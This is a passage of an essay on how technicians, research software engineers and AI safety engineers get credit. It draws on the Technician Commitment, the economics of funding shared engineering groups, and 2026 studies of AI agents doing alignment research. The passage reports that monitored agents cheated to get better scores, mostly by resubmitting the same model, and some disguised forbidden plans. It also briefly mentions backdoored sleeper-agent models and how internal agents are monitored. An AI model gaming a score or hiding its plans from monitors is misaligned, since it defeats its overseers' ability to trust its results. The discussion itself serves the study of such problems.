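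This knowledge mattered most when something went wrong. Barley and Bechky sorted these problems into mistakes made by people, malfunctions of equipment, and enigmas, which nobody can explain. The same categories suit experiments on AI models. In the invented project on false claims about testing code, an evaluation script that cuts off long requests would be a malfunction. When another group repeated Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the planted behaviour faded and then returned, which is still an enigma.

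The scientists depended on their technicians' knowledge, but it brought the technicians little standing. Credit depended on rank, which in turn depended on formal education and the right to say what the experiment was for. Barley and Bechky observed a small number of laboratories and didn't count how often technicians missed out on authorship, so their study is better evidence of how scientists' and technicians' knowledge fit together than of how unfairly credit was divided.

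### What signatories of the Technician Commitment promise

In May 2017 the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, with support from the Science Council, launched the Technician Commitment, in which universities and research institutes pledge to act on four themes. As Imperial College London explains them, "visibility" means that people inside and outside the institution can see who its technicians are and what they contribute. "Recognition" means helping technicians gain professional registration and awards, "career development" means providing clear, documented routes to promotion, and "sustainability" means preserving technical skills and using them fully. None of these definitions mentions authorship directly.

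The head of the institution has to approve the pledge and name someone to lead the work. Naming a lead matters because universities had rarely had anyone responsible for all their technicians, according to *Inception to Impact*, the Technician Commitment's 2024 collection of case studies. A year after joining, the institution assesses itself and writes a two-year plan, which outside reviewers comment on. It later reports on what the plan achieved and writes a three-year plan. But each institution decides what to put in its plan, so one could promise a newsletter and another a new promotion system.

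Jackson (2026), in *Synergies and Gaps in Support for Technical Career Development*, used Google's Gemini to sort the 3,558 actions promised in these 104 plans by subject and concluded that signatories needed more prescriptive national guidance. The most common themes were communication and visibility, networking and presenting, and career pathways. Many actions in the first two themes are cheap. A department can start a newsletter in a month without changing anyone's grade, whereas a new promotion route needs money and the personnel department's agreement.

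Signing the Commitment can have little effect at first. The University of Cambridge, a founding signatory, has at least 1,300 technical staff in more than 150 departments, and it found that most of them hadn't heard of the Commitment. It began with a quarterly newsletter, which now reaches 2,700 people, including technical managers and research assistants. The University of Essex let its technicians make some of the spending decisions, and since 2021 it has paid for nearly 80 projects they proposed, including diving equipment for underwater research and time away from normal duties.

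The Technician Commitment (2026) reports that the number of organisations taking part, including supporters such as learned societies, has grown from 36 to over 150 in six countries, and that 70 institutions have won its Impact Awards. These figures show that the scheme is popular with employers, but they don't show whether technicians are better off.

### What technicians noticed

Two surveys from 2021 give the clearest evidence. The Technician Commitment's *Technical workforce research to identify tangible change and global opportunities* reports that the TALENT programme, a publicly funded project on technical careers, received 1,766 usable responses from 90 British universities and 16 research institutes. York Consulting surveyed technicians for an independent review of the Commitment, summarised in Technician Commitment (2021).

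| Survey | What technicians said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TALENT | Technical staff don't get appropriate credit for research | 63% |
| TALENT | They had considered leaving the profession in the past three years | 47% |
| York Consulting | The Commitment had made technicians more visible in their institution | More than 1 in 3 |
| York Consulting | It had made technicians more recognised there | 1 in 3 |
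| York Consulting | It had improved career development there | 1 in 5 |
| York Consulting | It had improved the sustainability of technical skills there | 1 in 5 |

The figure on credit comes from *Lack of recognition is “exacerbated by a lack of understanding”* in Research Professional News, and the figure on leaving comes from *‘Just a technician?’ Not any more!*, an article from the higher education think tank HEPI. People who fill in a survey about technicians' problems may be unhappier than those who don't, so 63% could be too high. Some of York Consulting's respondents worked at institutions that had only just signed the Commitment, which would make its effect look smaller.

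York Consulting also surveyed the people who led the work at each institution, who saw more progress than the technicians did. The leads knew how many committees and policies they had created, while a technician would notice only the ones that reached their own laboratory. For example, many signatories had rewritten their authorship policies to cover technicians, but these policies help only if the professor writing the paper reads them.

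York Consulting concluded that career development probably mattered most to technicians, and that they still perceived a ceiling on their careers. The way universities promote people helps explain the ceiling. Lecturers can usually apply for promotion based on their own record, which consists largely of papers and grants. Universities normally grade a technician's post by its duties, so a technician who becomes outstanding at the same job stays on the same grade. To move up, technicians have to wait for a senior post to become vacant or persuade the university that their own job has grown. For many, a senior post means managing other people and doing less of the work they are good at.

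Some universities have added routes for technicians to advance without becoming managers. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *UH Technician Commitment Self Assessment and Action Plan*, its roughly 300 technical staff could once advance only by becoming managers, but can now also advance as teachers or as specialists in particular equipment and techniques. Tidmarsh (2026) describes similar routes at Manchester Metropolitan University, with separate ones for staff who support research and staff who support teaching.

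In the most rigorous check on the Commitment so far, *Evaluating system-level impacts of the UK Technician Commitment*, Bates and Noyes (2026) analysed national records of university staff from 2012/13 to 2022/23, roughly five years on either side of the launch. They looked for changes under all four themes and found only that signatories had more technicians in senior roles.

That finding is compatible with what the technicians said in 2021. If a university with 300 technicians doubles its senior posts from 6 to 12, the increase looks impressive in the data, but 288 technicians still don't have a senior post. Even so, senior technicians sit on committees where nobody previously spoke for technical staff, and Bates and Noyes consider them necessary for further change.

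Staff records can show a person's grade but not whether a paper named them. Universities also classify similar technical jobs differently, as Wonkhe's *Technical professionals are set to return to staff data collection* explains. For part of the period, universities in England could choose whether to report on non-academic staff, though reporting is due to become compulsory again. Institutions that signed the Commitment early may already have been planning to create senior posts, so the Commitment may not have caused the increase.

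Attribution has been slower to change. Earlham Institute's *EI Technician Commitment Action Plan 2026–2029* (2026) still lists the visibility and attribution of technical contributions, and clearer routes to promotion, among the areas needing further work. From 2027, signatories will rate themselves on a scale from "embryonic" to "embedded", according to the Technician Commitment's *Evaluating Impact*. This should make it harder to present a long list of activities as progress, although the institutions will still do the rating.

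### How research software engineers got a name

Technicians had a recognised job with low status, but people who wrote research software in universities often had no recognised job. A physicist might spend most of a two-year research post writing a simulation that the whole department used, and publish only one paper. Her contract would end with the grant, and a committee choosing the next lecturer would see a weak publication record. The department would then lose the only person who understood the simulation.

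The Software Sustainability Institute, started in 2010 with public funding and led from the University of Edinburgh, took up this problem as part of its work to improve research software. At a workshop it held in Oxford in 2012, a group of participants chose the name "research software engineer" for someone who combines professional programming with an understanding of research. *The Research Software Engineer* (2012), by Rob Baxter, Neil Chue Hong (the Institute's director), Dirk Gorissen and colleagues, made the case for the job.

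In 2012 James Hetherington, who also co-wrote the paper, set up a central group of research software engineers at University College London to work on other departments' research, and many universities later started similar groups. An association of research software engineers followed in 2013, and in 2019 it became a charity, the Society of Research Software Engineering. In 2015 a government research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, opened fellowships for people in the role.

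The Institute's main contribution was to bring these people together and give funders evidence that they mattered. Its *UK Research Software Survey 2014* collected answers from 417 researchers at 15 research-intensive universities. Among the researchers, 92% used research software, and 69% said their research would not be practical without it. More than half (56%) wrote software themselves, and about a fifth of those had no training in how to do it. The survey did not show how universities treated the people who wrote the software. A central group can improve these people's contracts without changing how academic committees judge them.

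The campaign sought to create a separate job title, whereas Elon Musk tried to abolish one at xAI. Both positions were reasonable because the employers worked differently. British universities attach pay grades, promotion rules and grant budgets to categories of staff. A programmer without a category is judged as a weak academic or a general IT worker, so a new title was a practical step towards new rules. A company that already has a career structure for engineers gains much less from another title.

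### How a central group pays for itself

Most central groups recover much of their cost from the projects they work on. A researcher planning a grant application asks the group how long the software will take and budgets for that many days. If the application succeeds, the group assigns an engineer, often part-time for several months, and the grant pays the group. The university employs the engineer throughout.

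The following figures are invented. A group has six engineers, who cost £75,000 each a year including pensions and office space, and a leader who costs £100,000. Its total cost is therefore £550,000. Each engineer works 220 days a year, and the group aims to charge for 75% of them, or 165 days. The rest go on training, holidays from project work and helping with applications. The daily rate is:

£550,000 ÷ (6 × 165) = £550,000 ÷ 990 ≈ £556

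A project that needs an engineer for 60 days would pay about £33,300. British research councils normally pay only 80% of a project's full cost, so the university has to pay about £6,700 of this.

The group has to sell all 990 days to break even, which takes 16.5 such projects a year. If one application in four succeeds, researchers need to include the group in 66 applications a year. The number that succeed will vary by chance, and the table shows how much it varies for groups of different sizes. The last column gives the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, as a percentage of the average.

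| Engineers | Applications a year | Average number funded | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.75 | 52% |
| 6 | 66 | 16.5 | 21% |
| 24 | 264 | 66 | 11% |

*All figures are invented and assume that applications succeed or fail independently.*

An engineer working alone would win no projects in about one year in 24. No department could sensibly offer that person a permanent contract based on grants, which is why so many programmers had temporary ones. The number of projects won by the group of six still typically varies by about 3.5, worth around £117,000, so the university must be willing to cover the shortfall in a bad year. A group of 24 can plan much more confidently, but it needs researchers to write 264 applications.

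Maintenance is harder to fund this way, because a grant pays for software only while the project lasts. If a library breaks two years later, no grant covers the repair. The group could set aside 22 days of each engineer's year for old code, leaving 858 days to sell and raising the day rate 15% to £641. That would be a reasonable price for keeping published results usable, but a researcher comparing quotes might prefer a cheaper group that doesn't set aside this time.

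Charging also makes it harder for researchers without grants to get help. A well-funded professor can buy 60 days of the group's time, but a doctoral student with no grant can't buy even five, despite having a better idea. Some universities therefore pay part of the group's cost centrally so that it can give a little time away.

Payment can also affect credit, because a scientist who has bought 60 days of an engineer's time from another department may see the engineer as a supplier rather than a possible author. But the same grant probably also pays a junior scientist's whole salary, and that doesn't stop the junior scientist from being an author. A group can avoid the argument by agreeing on authorship when it agrees on the price.

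### How well the comparison fits AI safety teams

Like the technicians, research engineers on safety teams know things that never reach the written method, although code preserves more than a laboratory notebook does. Anyone with the training script can see which optimizer an engineer used, but the script won't usually show that she tried two others first, or that one library silently drops part of the data. Details like these held up Daniel Ziegler's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results.

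Their work, like that of Boyle's assistants, can also go unnoticed until something fails. If an engineer keeps 60 training runs going without a crash, the scientist sees 60 results and has no reason to think about the engineer.

Like research software engineers, engineers in AI safety can also be undervalued when they are judged by their papers, particularly at universities and small institutes. Someone who spends two years building a good testing environment for a safety lab could look weak beside a colleague who used it for four papers. People who write a lot of research code do tend to have lower h-indexes, though age may explain much of that.

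AI safety engineers and university technicians are paid very differently. Some AI employers offer engineers and scientists the same pay range, and some safety engineers earn more than the professors whose technicians answered the TALENT survey. High pay makes it easier for engineers to leave an employer who denies them credit for a discovery, though it doesn't give them that credit. A university technician who has spent 15 years mastering one department's microscopes has fewer other jobs to choose from.

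Secrecy makes the engineers' position worse. A research software engineer can send a future employer a link to her code, and the university can praise her work in public. An engineer who hardened the systems around an unreleased model may not be able to describe the job. An AI company would find it hard to keep the part of the Technician Commitment that promises to make contributions visible outside the institution. Shapin's explanation for the assistants' obscurity also applies more widely inside a company. Everyone who reports that the company's model is safe depends on the company for their wages, so outsiders have the same reason to doubt the scientists as the engineers.

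The most important difference for authorship is that in machine learning the software is part of the experiment. If an engineer changes the learning rate in a training script, the team studies a different model, whereas a technician who repairs a microscope usually leaves the cells as they were. Some technicians also make the thing that scientists study, for example by growing cells, but engineers do so in nearly every safety experiment that involves training. An engineer who writes the training code therefore has a stronger claim to authorship than someone who maintains general equipment. The staff who run the computing cluster are closer to traditional technicians.

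A safety team could buy only some of its work by the day. An engineer from a central group could build a sandbox in 60 days from a clear description, or add a feature to a shared tool like Inspect. She would be less useful for debugging, because the 60 days might be over by the time she knew the study well enough to help.

### Remedies that safety teams could use

Some of the universities' remedies depend on conditions that an AI company doesn't have. Awards and newsletters make sense at Cambridge, where technicians are spread over 150 departments and many people don't know what technicians do. On a safety team of 20, the scientists already know who the engineers are. Charging projects by the day makes little sense at a company that pays all its staff from one budget, although managers could record the days engineers spend on each project to see which projects use the most engineering.

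A better candidate comes from the TALENT Commission, the policy inquiry run by the TALENT programme. It recommended that publishers require authors to say, when they submit a manuscript, how they have recognised technical colleagues, according to Advance HE (2022). A company could ask the same question when it approves a safety paper for release, and a conference could include it in its checklist. Answering would take a few minutes, and might remind authors of the colleague who built the log that their main result depends on. They could still give a poor answer, so the company should let engineers see it before the paper goes out.

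Specialist routes like Hertfordshire's should suit small safety institutes and university labs. Large companies already promote engineers without making them managers, but a nonprofit with 15 staff may have a career ladder only for researchers. It could write down what a senior engineer has to achieve, such as building a tool that three other teams rely on or finding errors that changed a paper's conclusion. Someone who knows the code would have to judge this, because the number of users alone would favour general tools over difficult ones.

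People should also be able to move between career routes. In its final report in February 2025, the TALENT programme asked employers to allow moves between technical and academic jobs and to recognise that the boundary between them was blurring, according to the Technician Commitment's *Research report highlights transformational changes for UK technical workforce*. Employers that still separate scientists from engineers should do the same. An engineer who has been choosing research questions for a year should be able to apply for a scientist job with evidence of that work, without first having to publish papers.

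Safety teams could learn just as much from how hard it has been to measure the Commitment's effect. Bates and Noyes could identify a change only because they had data from before the Commitment began. A company that wants to know whether its single title works should start recording now who leads projects, who gets promoted and who leaves. It should also survey its engineers anonymously, because in 2021 the people in charge of the universities' efforts had a more positive view than the technicians did.

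The central group is the remedy most worth copying for university labs and small nonprofits. A lab with one or two safety projects can't keep an engineer busy all year or guarantee her salary for the next. Ten such labs could share six engineers on permanent contracts, with a funder covering shortfalls in bad years and paying for upkeep directly. To avoid the 60-day problem, the group could lend each engineer to only two or three labs, for a year or more at a time, so that she learns what their experiments are meant to find out.

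## AI agents that do the engineering: tests from 2026

Small labs might not need to share engineers if AI agents could write and run their code. In the summer of 2026, two research groups published tests of how much of a project agents could do, both relying mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did much better in the test that gave them a score to improve than in the one that gave them an open question.

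### An open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. They asked each submission's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, to review the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

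One of the questions came from researchers at the AI Security Institute, who wanted to know whether they could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other came from the University of Toronto and concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old, and the researchers wanted a detector that would raise an alarm only if accuracy had dropped.

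Each agent had five days, later extended to six, along with $3,000 to spend on running Claude, rented GPUs and access to the web. It could send its drafts to AI reviewers and start other agents to help it.

The agents were able to do the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent working on the Toronto question traced the fault to a missing directory. When a repeat of its experiment on another model seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found a mistake. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the agents might fail had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People did have to fix one bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, and also supplied credentials and set up the repositories.

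The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1.

The agent studying personality picked five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It judged how strongly the model showed a trait mainly by counting words from a list. But it had also trained the model on text typical of that trait, so the model might have learned only the vocabulary. David Africa, one of the Institute's authors, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen also thought the detector the agent recommended instead mostly copied existing methods. Both papers were also hard to read and over the page limit.

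The two agents could tell when an idea had failed but rarely found a better one, though neither was short of time or money. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other gave up six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course in the remaining 110. Both ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

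Africa did consider one result significant. Training a model on the style of a misaligned model, without the harmful content, didn't make it misbehave more widely. Betley's team had built *Emergent Misalignment* around a similarly odd result, but the agent treated this as one finding among many.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Stephan Rabanser, a co-author of the Toronto paper, was also on the core team that ran the study, and the team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The design may also have encouraged weak negative results, since the agents had to produce a paper even if they had little to report.

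Still, the reviewers' complaints are specific enough for other experts to check. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the Toronto question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the resulting paper had much the same weaknesses, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. It is less certain how long the finding will hold. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research, and they planned to run more tests with newer models.

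### A score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems that already had tests. The target models might agree with a user's mistaken belief, comply with a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak, or obey instructions hidden in the data they were processing. They might also seek power, lie under pressure, make claims a source doesn't support, show social bias, reveal private information, exploit loopholes in a goal, or hide their uncertainty.

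Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey that other agents had compiled, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could see the scores and build on each other's code.

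For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests, which for three tests is the cube root of the shares multiplied together. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one of the tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

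The best methods worked on all ten problems. They also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in technical safety research and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They were paid $150 an hour and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Chen and colleagues implemented and tested the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven of the problems. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

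Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them. The agents could, and their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of the agents' lead could be luck. If every method were equally good and scores typically varied by 2 points by chance, the best of 150 would look about 5 points better than it really was, and the best of four human ideas only about 2 points better. The extra test partly guards against this. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas.

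Starting from a human idea didn't help much either. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the results were similar. But the agents without an idea had still read the survey of human research. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods relied on one general approach, which built on earlier published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the score on that problem fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran this test only once. So the agents may have needed other people's research more than advice from these 28 researchers.

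The agents also needed supervision. An AI monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating, though the monitor may have missed some cases.

In a separate early study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% in simulated conversations that tested for all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. As with safety changes to Gemini, a fix for one problem could make another worse, but the agent had far fewer requirements to balance.

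Chen and Kirchner were affiliated with Anthropic, so the company had a stake in the result. The results are still compatible with those of Kirgis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the problems and decided how to measure success. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to decide for themselves what evidence would be enough, and they did that badly.

### The companies' own figures

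AI companies can measure how agents perform in everyday research, but so far they have mostly evaluated their own. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

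By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The total includes time agents spend on bad ideas. OpenAI also found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

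OpenAI then sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the tokens. That share would be small even if agents did all the planning, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while a training script takes hundreds of lines. The token count is therefore weak evidence that people still do the planning, but OpenAI says separately that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

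The figures can't show whether engineers or scientists delegate more, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure. But OpenAI describes one change in how engineers and scientists work together. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its office hours to spend the time improving its systems.

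Anthropic published its own index later in September, using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

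Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so staff who wrote more about using Claude could have raised the figure without changing how they worked. The index also covers much more than safety. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The company called this figure conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

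An outside review of an earlier Anthropic self-assessment gives some reason for caution. In February, Anthropic assessed the risks of automated AI research, partly by surveying its staff. METR (2026) thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and said the report had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The September index uses work records, so not all of these criticisms apply to it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from other organisations with roughly the same access as its staff. These evaluators could check the ratings against the work itself.

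### Which tasks moved to agents

The table sorts the evidence from the two studies by the ten steps of a safety experiment. The last column follows the usual division between the jobs and is partly a judgement call.

| Task | What agents did | What people still did | Who usually does that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Chose methods for a given problem | Set the questions | Scientist |
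| Designing the study | Designed experiments, some of them badly | Chose the tests and rules, or reviewed the design | Scientist |
| Preparing data and test environment | Prepared most of the training data | Checked the tests and kept them hidden | Both |
| Writing the training code | Nearly all of it | Set limits on permitted methods | Both |
| Running it at scale | Hundreds of runs | Set budgets and provided access | Engineer |
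| Debugging | Fixed nearly every fault | Repaired the agents' own software | Engineer |
| Reading the outputs | Graded many of them | Decided what the grades should measure | Scientist |
| Analysing the results | Found errors, but sometimes claimed too much | Judged whether the evidence was enough | Scientist |
| Writing up | Drafted whole papers | Asked for clearer versions | Scientist |
| Maintaining the code | Neither study tested this | Not tested | Engineer |

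The agents took over most of the middle of the list, which is mainly engineering. This fits a benchmark described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which tests whether an AI system can rerun published research from its code and data. The success rate was about 20% in 2024, and 15 months later it was near the maximum.

When coding gets faster, other tasks take up more of the working week. Suppose a researcher spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on code and agents cut that to three hours. The same work now takes 19 hours, so she gets about 2.1 times as much done. The tasks that agents didn't speed up now take 84% of her time, up from 40%. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

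The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of the amount of research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), who works at METR, pointed out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Assuming the new code was as good as the old, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree.

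### Engineers, scientists and the remaining work

Scientists keep most of the remaining tasks in the table, but they may have lost some work too. The 28 researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues were doing a scientist's job when they proposed new training methods, and on problems with good tests, the agents seemed to manage without their help. A scientist whose main skill is suggesting methods may therefore be easier to replace than an engineer who can build a test that people trust.

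People may not keep the job of choosing what to do next either. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June figures, the share of cases in which a model picked a better next step in a research session than a person had rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But picking one good step is easier than running a project. The agents in the shadow evaluation took many sensible steps, including catching their own errors, and still spent days on a paper that their reviewers rejected.

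Engineers got new work building and controlling the systems that agents work in. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep the agents away from the hidden test, and set up monitors to read the agents' code before any method could get a score. Kirgis and colleagues divided their work in a fairly traditional way. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conceived the project, while Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz implemented the agents and led the analysis of the agents' logs. In this case, building the system earned Kirgis first authorship, shared with Kapoor.

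Specifying the work also becomes more important. A scientist who gives an agent a task is using the hand-off arrangement, except that the reply comes in minutes instead of half a day. The agent may still pick an optimizer without telling anyone. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by requiring agents to write short papers before training. A monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected it if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the run. Teams could use the same rule for human engineers, who also forget to mention default settings.

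Checking, like debugging, needs both an engineer's and a scientist's knowledge. In the invented project, Kaya wrote a short script to count false claims. An agent could write that script in a minute, but the personality study suggests that it might choose phrases that are easy to count, train the model to avoid them and report that the model had become honest.

Hiding the tests from agents makes cheating harder, but it can also keep agents from finding faults they might have fixed. In the invented project, an agent that never saw the requests couldn't notice that the evaluation script was cutting them short, so a person would have to read some of them exactly as the model received them.

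People can't check everything this way. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues collected would take one person 20 working weeks. Anthropic monitors its internal agents on a larger scale. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of the most serious. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that some errors in alignment research could get past both agents and people, leaving a company wrongly confident that its model was safe. More checkers wouldn't help much with an error that none of them could recognise.

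A hybrid researcher-engineer seems best placed to work with agents, because the same person can specify an experiment, read the code and judge the result. But a hybrid working alone has no colleague to check the work, and agents that share a blind spot are a poor substitute. Instead of dividing the work into research and coding, a team of two might do better if one person wrote the specification and the other checked what the agents produced, with the two swapping roles on the next project. Both would then practice choosing tests and finding mistakes, which an engineer who only kept the agents running would not.

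## "AI safety needs great engineers": the 2021 claim five years on

In November 2021, when language models could do little of an engineer's job, Anthropic engineer Andy Jones published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting his company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same. Anthropic still called engineering a bottleneck in an interpretability job advert in June 2026, although agents had by then taken over much of the coding.

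### Jones's argument and his reason for making it

Jones started from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He thought some of the problems people feared in future AI systems might already exist in GPT-3, and that solving them there might help later. Safety researchers had previously only been able to predict what might go wrong, but now they could run experiments. These experiments needed a lot of custom software, and a single project could have several hundred thousand lines of code, or even millions. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on software of that size.

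He also thought that large models had changed the order of the work. Researchers used to write a rough prototype that engineers then cleaned up. A prototype that ran on a large model needed serious engineering from the start, so a researcher with a simple script could no longer get very far alone. As examples of how the jobs had mixed, he noted that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers, and that one of the "most pure researchers" at Anthropic had spent a week rewriting the rules that programs on different machines use to call each other.

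Jones wrote that readers should apply if they could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. They didn't need to know much machine learning. He guessed that a good developer who already knew the mathematics could learn enough in a few months of full-time study.

The post was also a recruiting document. Six days after publishing it, Jones emailed a mailing list for women in machine learning, calling the post a "long-form pitch for the role" and linking to the job advert (*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, 2021). The claim could still be true, since a company short of engineers would advertise for them, and Jones could see the shortage from the inside. But he had good reason to stress the shortage and little reason to ask whether something else limited the work more.

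The shortage looks narrower in Jones's replies to readers than in the title. One reader was surprised by the claim because most people at the local meetups they had attended seemed to be software engineers. Jones answered that many engineers didn't know about the jobs, that few had experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers". The company also required staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco, and he admitted that it lost some talent as a result. These requirements may have been sensible, but they were part of the reason Anthropic found engineers scarce.

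A year later, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) argued that safety also needed designers and product managers, to turn ideas for safer AI into systems that people would use. Ought was building a research tool called Elicit and was hiring for it. Its engineering work included a layer of software that let Elicit switch to another model when one failed. Ought and Anthropic each described the shortage in terms of what they were building, which makes either claim hard to extend to the whole field.

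### What it means to be short of engineers

The claim that AI safety needs engineers might mean that engineering vacancies are hard to fill, that a lack of engineering limits how much research gets done, or that engineering matters more than other work. One can be true without the others. A nonprofit might spend a year looking for an engineer to rebuild its website while its research carries on as before. A university lab might have ten good experiments that nobody can build but no money for an engineer, so it would have no vacancy and wouldn't appear in hiring statistics.

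The claim about output should matter most to a funder. Economists would describe it as a claim about the binding constraint, the input that would raise output most if there were a little more of it, given the present supply of the others. Jones made this kind of claim when he wrote that a shortage of engineers limited Anthropic's safety work.

In 2024 a member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper that found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. That is surely right, but the paper would also have been impossible without GPUs or the idea of using sparse autoencoders. The comment shows that the team needed engineers, but not that another engineer would have helped it more than anything else.

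In the same comment, the team member said that the most important hire at that time was a manager, because a lack of managers would probably limit the team's growth. Later that year Anthropic wrote about the same team that "we need more engineers". Both could be true, since a team with more vacancies for engineers than for managers may still need a manager before it can make good use of new engineers.

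### How much faster engineering can help

The following figures are invented. A researcher who does everything alone takes ten weeks to finish a project and spends six of them on implementation, which here means writing, running and fixing code. The other four go on choosing the question, designing the study, interpreting the results and writing up. If implementation becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes 4 + 6/*s* weeks, and the researcher's output rises by a factor of:

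10 / (4 + 6/*s*)

| Speed of implementation | Weeks per project | Output | Share of time spent on implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 8 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 1.43 | 43% |
| 5 times as fast | 5.2 | 1.92 | 23% |
| 20 times as fast | 4.3 | 2.33 | 7% |
| Instant | 4 | 2.50 | 0% |

Halving the implementation time therefore raises output by 43%, and a fivefold speed-up nearly doubles it. Faster coding can never raise output beyond 2.5 times its original level, because the other four weeks remain.

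The binding constraint changes much earlier than this limit suggests. At the start, cutting implementation time by a tenth saves 0.6 weeks, while cutting everything else by a tenth saves 0.4. Once implementation is 1.5 times as fast, it takes four weeks, the same as everything else, so the two savings are equal. After a fivefold speed-up, cutting implementation by another tenth saves only 0.12 weeks. Yet going from 1.5 to 5 times as fast still raises output by more than half, so engineering can be well worth improving even after it stops being the binding constraint, especially if agents make the improvement cheap.

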